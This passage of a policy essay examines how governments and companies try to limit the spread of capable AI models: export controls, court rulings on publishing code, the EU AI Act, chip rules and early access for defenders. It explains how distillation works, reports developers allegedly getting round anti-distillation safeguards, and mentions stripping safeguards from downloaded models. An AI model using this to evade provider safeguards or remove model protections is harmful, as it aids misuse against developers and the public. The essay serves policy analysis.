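The American measures of 2026 mostly affected companies that were already restricting access. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations before the government ordered it to do more. Dawn reported in the summer that OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for its hosted model GPT-5.6. The voluntary review appears to cover the same kind of company. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. That threat also works best against a developer that provides hosted access and could lose it.

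A developer that offers its model only as a hosted service is easier to regulate because it can still withdraw the model. This may give companies a reason to publish the weights instead, which nobody can reverse. If review is slow or unpredictable for closed models and absent for open ones, an undecided developer can avoid it by releasing an open model.

The gap exists for foreign developers because the United States lacks authority over them, but for American developers it is largely a political choice, since Meta and Nvidia are as subject to American law as Anthropic is. Congress could require every American developer to submit models for testing before release and punish those that refused. The courts would then have to decide whether the government may stop someone from publishing model weights.

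### The hydrogen bomb article

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and courts are especially hostile to orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1979 the government obtained such an order against the *Progressive*, a small political magazine, to block an article by Howard Morland, who had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified documents and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it.

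In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March that barred the magazine from publishing the article. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He considered it less harmful to restrict free speech by mistake than to mistakenly allow an article that might contribute to a nuclear war.

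All three conditions held at first. The magazine was in Wisconsin, the Act covered the information, and officials had seen the article before it went to print. But the court's order did not bind other people who had worked out similar facts. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who objected to the government's handling of the case, described the bomb's design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeal court had ruled, and the *Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

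The injunction therefore delayed the article by a little under six months, about as long as the public waited for the two students' copy of GPT-2. It also made the article famous and provoked Hansen. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful.

### Bernstein and source code

As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. At the time, the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and in 1993 it told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

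In May 1999, a federal appeal court ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing rules restricted speech in advance. It found the rules unlawful because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, without a firm deadline or proper court review.

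The ruling has less legal force than its fame suggests. The court withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Later in 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the encryption rules violated that protection.

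American courts have not yet decided how these principles apply to weights. Publishing weights lets others examine the model and check claims about it, much like publishing data with a paper. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an explanation, and most people download them to run the model. The judges in *Bernstein* limited their reasoning to source code, not the machine-readable form of a program, which weights resemble more closely.

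Even if a court treated weights as speech, it could allow some restrictions. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against a website for posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was partly speech but found that the law targeted what the program did. A rule against publishing models that can carry out cyberattacks might survive on the same grounds, especially if it had clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A rule that let officials block any model they considered dangerous would have the faults that the judges in *Bernstein* identified.

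### Europe's duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act regulates the release of open-weight models but doesn't forbid it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is similarly capable. A developer that publishes any other general-purpose model under a free licence is exempt from most of the paperwork, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

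The safety duties apply to open models above the threshold too. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to publish, but must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

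The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

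Whether a fine deters a dissenting developer depends on its size and likelihood:

the developer gains by breaking the rule if G > qF

An unlawful release is profitable if the developer expects to gain more from it than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay. A company with a turnover of €1 billion faces a fine of at most €30 million. If it puts the chance of paying at one in three, the expected fine is at most €10 million, and a release worth more than that is profitable. For a developer with no European business, the chance of paying may be close to zero.

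The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and making weights available for download can count as doing so. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold. A foreign developer above the threshold must appoint a representative in the EU. But if it ignores the rules and has no European assets, the Commission has little to seize and would have to enforce the rules through the companies that host or use its models.

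A developer can also exclude Europe from its licence. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models. Such a clause may deter large businesses, but it doesn't stop a European who ignores the licence from downloading the model.

### China's draft export controls

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and openness in AI in a speech on 17 July 2026. Some observers took this as a promise to keep allowing open-weight releases. Webster points out that Xi called for security and control in the next of his four main points, and that Chinese policy has paired openness with control for years. Webster doubted that fear of political dissent would lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors its internet closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger.

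By late July there were also reports that Beijing was considering export limits on open-weight models (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *Announcement No. 48*, 2026).

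The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue* (2026) divides the 23 into six proposed prohibitions and 17 licence requirements. The prohibitions include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, which fits Webster's guess about cyber risk.

The draft would also require a licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests: it used 10²⁶ training operations, has two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October and only four had reached the second, including Kimi K3. The third test is much broader, because a model could qualify by its score on a single measure and the draft names no official ranking.

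Despite these thresholds, the draft would do little to stop open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, so the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain free to share. For new open-source releases, the ministry promises automatic licences that companies would receive almost as soon as they applied, according to a Xinhua report on the ministry's answers (Xie and Huang, 2026). The promise makes little sense for technologies that the draft prohibits outright, and it is unclear which technologies those are. A general model that writes malicious code well might count as prohibited technology or as an ordinary large model.

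Even if licences were automatic, officials would learn of each release beforehand and could stop granting them automatically if a model worried them. But the draft may have sped up releases at first. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final, since it will not cover models that are already public.

The Chinese draft and the American order restrict opposite things. Under the draft, a Chinese company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or website is not exporting technology, because the model stays in China. This approach suits a government that wants to protect its companies' inventions, which ChinaTalk identifies as one of the rules' main purposes. It does less to prevent misuse, since foreign criminals could still use a model hosted in China.

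The list was still a draft in mid-November, after public consultation closed. One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this includes licences for model weights. A free public download is less certain to count, although ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract.

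| Measure | Publishing weights | Hosted access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Did not arise, as Anthropic kept the weights private | Licence needed for every foreign user | Lifted by 1 July 2026 |
| US rule of January 2025 | Exempt | Not the target; the rule controlled transfers of closed weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| US review of August 2026 | Reportedly exempt | Voluntary review before release | Final, but text unpublished |
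| EU AI Act, above the systemic-risk line | Allowed, with safety duties | Allowed, with the same duties | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| China's draft export list | Automatic licence for most open-source releases | Not an export | Draft, with registration in force |

### What a ban on Chinese open models could reach

American officials considered going further in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions were "on the table". The White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight*.

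Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had listed no Chinese developer over distillation.

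Listing a company restricts what Americans can send it, including chips and software, but would not in itself forbid them to download its models. The rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November limits the computing power available to Chinese developers, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), but it does not in itself forbid downloads either. Treasury sanctions could forbid all dealings with a developer. But the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. Judges have not decided whether weights qualify.

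A ban would have the most effect on companies in the United States. A bank or hospital would stop using a prohibited model because it has lawyers and auditors, and a reputation to protect. A government can control its own purchasing even more easily, because it can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models without forbidding anyone else to use them. Zhou reports that the US government is relying on such procurement bans, along with technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

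The law can also restrict the companies that host AI models. MacCarthy argues that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. Congress took this approach with TikTok in 2024, forbidding app stores and hosting companies to distribute the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, partly because of the personal data that TikTok collected. That reasoning may not extend to weights, because running them on one's own computer sends no data to China. Even a valid ban depends on the government's willingness to enforce it, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law.

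The law can also reach foreign developers when they look for customers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service. A country could require developers to pass safety tests before they sell anything there, and MacCarthy thinks this requirement would strengthen the American position in talks with China. It would have little effect on a developer that published for prestige or on principle and wanted no foreign income.

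A ban would have the least effect on copies that people already have. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects weights to spread worldwide within minutes and thinks a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and argues that driving a model underground would still make it harder to find and less attractive to use.

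The comparison is fair for casual users, but a model is easier to copy than a gun, and one surviving file can supply any number of people. A ban could still limit how many people use the largest models, because most would have to rent the hardware to run them. But cloud companies may not know which model a customer is running, and an attacker can rent from a provider in another country. An essay at Just Security adds that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse, while the identity checks they required would destroy the open access that makes such models useful.

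The timing of a ban therefore matters more than its severity. The Chinese government could have stopped GLM-5.3 during Z.ai's two-week hold with a single instruction to the company in Beijing. By December, anyone who wanted the weights had had three months to save them, and even if the American and Chinese governments banned the model together, they would have to find those copies one at a time.

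## Cutting off chips and the outputs of rival models

No government can recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have saved, but the United States can make it harder for Z.ai to train a much stronger successor. Even a developer that rejects every argument for restraint needs chips, which can't be copied like files. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for large training runs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A government that controls this supply can make a foreign developer less able to build the most capable models, even without the developer's agreement or legal authority over it.

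Some developers also rely on distillation, which means training on a rival's answers. The rival can try to stop this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that losing chips would affect a different stage of training from losing rivals' answers. Pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, needs a great deal of compute. Post-training can make more immediate use of another model's answers. Blocking distillation should therefore slow upgrades to existing models fairly soon, while a chip shortage should mainly hold back new flagship models.

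### How distillation works

The developer starts with its own model, known as the student, and a more capable one, known as the teacher. It then goes through five steps:

1. It gathers prompts for the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, which may include working as well as results.
3. It discards bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
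4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.
5. It tests the student and collects more examples where the results are weak.

Training in the fourth step reduces a quantity called the loss. For a single answer,

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most where it would have written something different.

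Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google, who described distillation in 2015, also used the probabilities that the teacher model gave to alternative answers. Hosted models usually return only text, so an outsider gets less information from each example and needs more examples.

Stanford researchers showed in March 2023 that the process could be cheap. They bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to fine-tune the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models. The training took three hours on eight chips. In a small blind comparison, people liked the resulting model, Alpaca, about as much as the OpenAI model.

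Later tests of this approach had weaker results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual knowledge, and they barely improved on tasks those answers did not cover. Starting with a stronger base model helped more than collecting more answers.

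Distillation worked much better for DeepSeek in January 2025. The company used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, including the reasoning steps, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition after this training, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without R1's answers. The Alibaba model was already strong, and the worked answers helped it use abilities it partly had.

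Distillation does not give the developer the teacher's weights or design, or any skill that the developer's prompts don't draw out. The new model can pick up the teacher's mistakes and may lack its safeguards. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for somebody else to build a better model.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, which it keeps from users. VOA reports that OpenAI linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot.

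Moonshot had rejected similar suggestions in July, before Anthropic published its figure, telling a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The two accounts could both be at least partly true, because a company could collect Claude's answers and still owe most of its progress to a better design. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered Reuters' questions in November.

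The 200 million exchanges are 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in 2025, so the alleged collection was large enough to matter. But the total covers several companies, and one long programming task can involve dozens of exchanges. The total also doesn't measure how many answers each company kept or how much its models improved.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The American companies hold the account records, but they have to infer who is behind an account, especially if the customer used an intermediary. The Chinese companies hold the training data. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and look for answers that resemble Claude's, but the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a model can pick up Claude's phrases from there. A convincing investigation would need both the account records and the training data.

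The best evidence that distillation mattered to Moonshot is indirect. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed Moonshot's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If that is true, Moonshot was getting something useful from its rivals' answers. But the source was anonymous, and both American accusers have a commercial interest in the complaint.

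Companies use these safeguards to notice when somebody is collecting answers on a large scale, stop the accounts responsible, and make each answer less useful as training material. Hiding a model's reasoning serves the last purpose, but it also makes the answers harder for honest customers to check.

Such measures work only if every developer with a model worth distilling adopts them. If Moonshot really did turn to Google and Meta, then how hard distillation is depends on the capable model that is easiest to copy. Developers can also distil open-weight models without opening an account, and DeepSeek expressly allowed this for R1. Safeguards on closed models can therefore protect only the abilities that developers cannot yet distil from an open-weight model.

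### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), confirmed that suppliers also needed a licence if the chips were for a Chinese-headquartered company in another country. Chinese developers could still rent computing time from foreign data centres. One company that rented it to them was Singapore-based Megaspeed, which used chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

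The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this rental. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

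The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 manages about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Reuters puts the limit at about 750 H100s, while Holos Ameryky, VOA's Ukrainian service, puts it at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The figures are consistent if the lower one refers to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have around 36,000 units each.

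According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between data centres that share workloads or computing resources, because those data centres count together. The rule also covers chips already in place if a data centre later starts using them for restricted customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that officials apply the rule when a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

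Chip suppliers are responsible for much of the enforcement. They have to obtain information about a data centre's customers and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, officials will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use.

The bureau reviews licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad stresses in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that the data centres must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, needs no licence, but the operator must report it.

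AnJie Broad also thinks it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. A data centre that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would exceed the limit only if it applies to them together.

The bureau also claims that older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of the chips, and it has urged companies that broke those rules to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

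Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever will use the chips, except for qualifying American companies. The government considers these countries likely routes for diversion.

### Competition with China and the effect on open release

American officials wrote the rule to limit what China and other rivals can do with American technology. The threats cited in the bureau's text include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing chip restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help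 protect America’s lead in the AI race".

None of these aims depends on whether a developer publishes its weights. A Chinese company that keeps its model secret faces the same limit as one that lets anyone download it, and American developers of open-weight models can buy as many chips as before. The rule also repeals the unenforced 2025 control on exporting model weights. The rule still affects open release because several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

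It may also give those developers a reason to publish their models' weights. The limit counts the chips a company uses to serve customers as well as those it uses for training, so a Chinese developer that sells hosted access abroad may need a licensed data centre. If it publishes the weights instead, an American or European company can run the model for its own customers, which probably does not count as providing computing power to the Chinese developer. The limit would therefore leave fewer new models but make open weights a more attractive way to distribute them.

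### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters published accounts from unnamed people familiar with the two companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November. One person said safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. Z.ai had still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

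Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. It had released a major model every six months since July 2025, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expected the gap between releases to grow to twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027, about six months later than on the usual schedule.

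The missed November date is the only delay in these accounts that has already happened, and the chip rule can explain little of it because the rule had only just begun. The other delays are forecasts. Moonshot's forecast also assumes the worst case, since the company could still rent below the limit and some providers may receive licences. The Business Times cites a report that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is some evidence that the rule has affected its plans. Moonshot declined to comment on the report.

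Longer intervals between releases would matter to the public even if each new model were as advanced for its time as the last. Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer, and each of its releases matched the closed models of four months earlier. If it released a model every six months, a new capability would take four to ten months to appear in an open-weight model, or seven on average. If it released one every twelve months, the wait would be four to sixteen months, or ten on average, which is about three months longer. The extra wait would be shorter if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta published similar models in between.

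### How long the control can last

Chinese chips are the most obvious substitute. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through long training runs. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, so he expects the rule to hurt them more.

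Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers for help, but the person who described its operations to Reuters said domestic capacity could not make up the shortfall. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could eventually leave China's industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. If he is right, the control slows Chinese developers now but will make later American controls less effective.

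Moonshot has also tried to rent more computing in Europe. Renting there would not by itself avoid the rule, because it applies to data centres in every foreign country. A European provider with covered Nvidia chips would need a licence to supply more than the permitted amount. Moonshot could rent smaller quantities from several providers, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly. Data centres connected closely enough to work as one would count together towards the limit.

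The American government could also weaken the control itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. China's foreign ministry says the November rule breaks agreements between the two countries, so the rule could become part of a trade bargain.

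Even a limit that nobody evades or relaxes becomes less effective as training methods improve. With 750 H100s working at about 40% of their rated speed, a developer would need just over two years to match the largest Chinese training runs to date. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every 8.4 months, as Kembery estimated, by early 2029 the same 750 chips could train an equally capable model in three months. The range around Kembery's estimate puts that point between 16 and 40 months from now.

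Developers with more chips also benefit from better methods, so the United States could keep its lead throughout this period. That lead would satisfy an official who wants American models to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it would help less against criminals, who need only a model good enough for a particular attack.

Z.ai is already trying to get more from smaller models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. By Z.ai's own account, a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. The release shows how a developer can keep putting out improvements while its next flagship is late.

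### Tools that need few chips

The limit is far too high to interfere with many of the tools that people want to suppress. The table compares four models with what a developer could do using 750 H100s, again at 40% of their rated speed.

| Model | Training required | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese models to date | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Just over two years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10²³ operations | 12 days |
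| First public version of Stable Diffusion (2022) | 150,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip | Under three days |
| Alpaca, a fine-tuned copy of LLaMA (2023) | 24 hours on one A100 | Far fewer chips are enough |

Training an image model like the first Stable Diffusion from scratch is well within the limit. People who make sexual deepfakes seldom need to train one, since a single gaming graphics card is often enough to alter a public model. The rule also applies to companies from particular countries, so it does not affect someone in London or Chicago who alters a model at home.

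The same is true of anyone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded language model or fine-tunes it for fraud or hacking. Cutting off Z.ai's chips can delay GLM-5.5 but cannot stop other people from improving GLM-5.3.

Chip controls can delay small models with new abilities, because developers often make these models by distilling larger ones, which the controls can delay. Anthropic built a Chrome attack with GLM-5.3-Flash for about $20, but only after Z.ai's published family of models had become capable enough. Once a capable small model is public, chip controls have little effect on who uses it, because running it takes so little computing power.

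## Partial restrictions: defenders first, supervised access and safer weights

A developer that expects a rival to publish a similar tool within months can still choose who gets its own version first. How much this helps depends on what those people fix before everyone else has the tool.

### Preparing for a tool to spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that current defences could not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed locking down weights, tracking chips and building safeguards into models to keep dangerous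 AI from terrorists.

Toner mainly argues that controlling the most advanced models is easier than controlling a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more to train each year, so few developers can build it. But attackers need only a model that is good enough for their purpose, and matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate that this cost falls about 1,000-fold in five years.

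She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls were easier to enforce because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even those controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

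Toner would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use the new model during this time, but much of the work needs no AI. Governments could train staff at power and water companies, plan how to recover from a large cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as examples, since she is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a given spread of AI would cause, partly because restricting the spread also blocks beneficial uses.

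Toner still wants some restriction. Delaying open releases and recognising dangers earlier both give people longer to prepare. She thought tests in early 2025 had already shown that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so preparations should have started then.

She admits that the buffer may be too short, or the repairs too difficult. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

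### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose defenders get a tool four months before attackers can download a similar one. Once attackers have it, they have a 10% chance each month of breaking into any system that its owner has not repaired. These numbers are invented. If a system stays exposed for *m* months, then

chance of a break-in = 1 − 0.9^m

Without the lead, the owner starts repairs on the day attackers get the tool.

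| Time needed for repairs | Months exposed without the lead | Months exposed with the lead | Chance of a break-in without the lead | Chance with the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 27% | 0% |
| 2 years | 24 | 20 | 92% | 88% |

A four-month lead for defenders removes the risk when repairs take three months but barely changes it when they take two years. Even if attacks were rarer, the lead could reduce the risk by at most about a sixth with two-year repairs.

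Both repair times are plausible for the same flaw, because a programmer may write a patch in a few days while a hospital may need years to replace old equipment that can't run it.

### Mythos Preview and the organisations that got it first

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt to use a lead this way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, on 7 April, the company gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

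On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations for Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later. If GLM-5.3 is comparable, as Anthropic's test of complete attacks suggests, the first partners had a lead of just under five months. The June group had less than three months, and part of that time went on meeting Anthropic's security requirements.

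The partners found flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems by the end of July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports far fewer repairs, with about 135,000 flaws and just over 9,300 released patches when Anthropic's own open-source findings are included.

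Those totals are rough because they come from 33 reports and organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

The record for open-source software is more detailed, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what its models find there. It showed these totals on 2 November:

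| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be false alarms. Only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch, and users aren't protected until they install it.

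In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and by then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used a public Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The lead was therefore more useful to a large company with its own engineers than to a volunteer project.

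*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is much more critical. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The count was 202 on 8 September, shortly after GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic's total of 629 includes patches released without a public notice, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, most of the reported open-source flaws had no known fix when the lead ended.

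VulnCheck also questions the quality of the findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. These rejections do not contradict the 94% that outside firms confirmed, because the newer service sends findings straight to maintainers without that review. But they do show that skipping the review leaves maintainers with more work.

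Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws in time. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic's help, and how many the partners would have found with models that were already public.

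Secrecy may have wasted some of the defenders' lead. Quartz (2026) reports that partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May and let them share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

Anthropic now plans for defenders to have a shorter lead. From January 2027 it will disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says other models increasingly find the same flaws, so the 90-day wait no longer keeps them private. It will agree to longer timetables for flaws in critical infrastructure and internet standards, where a four-month lead helps least.

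### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

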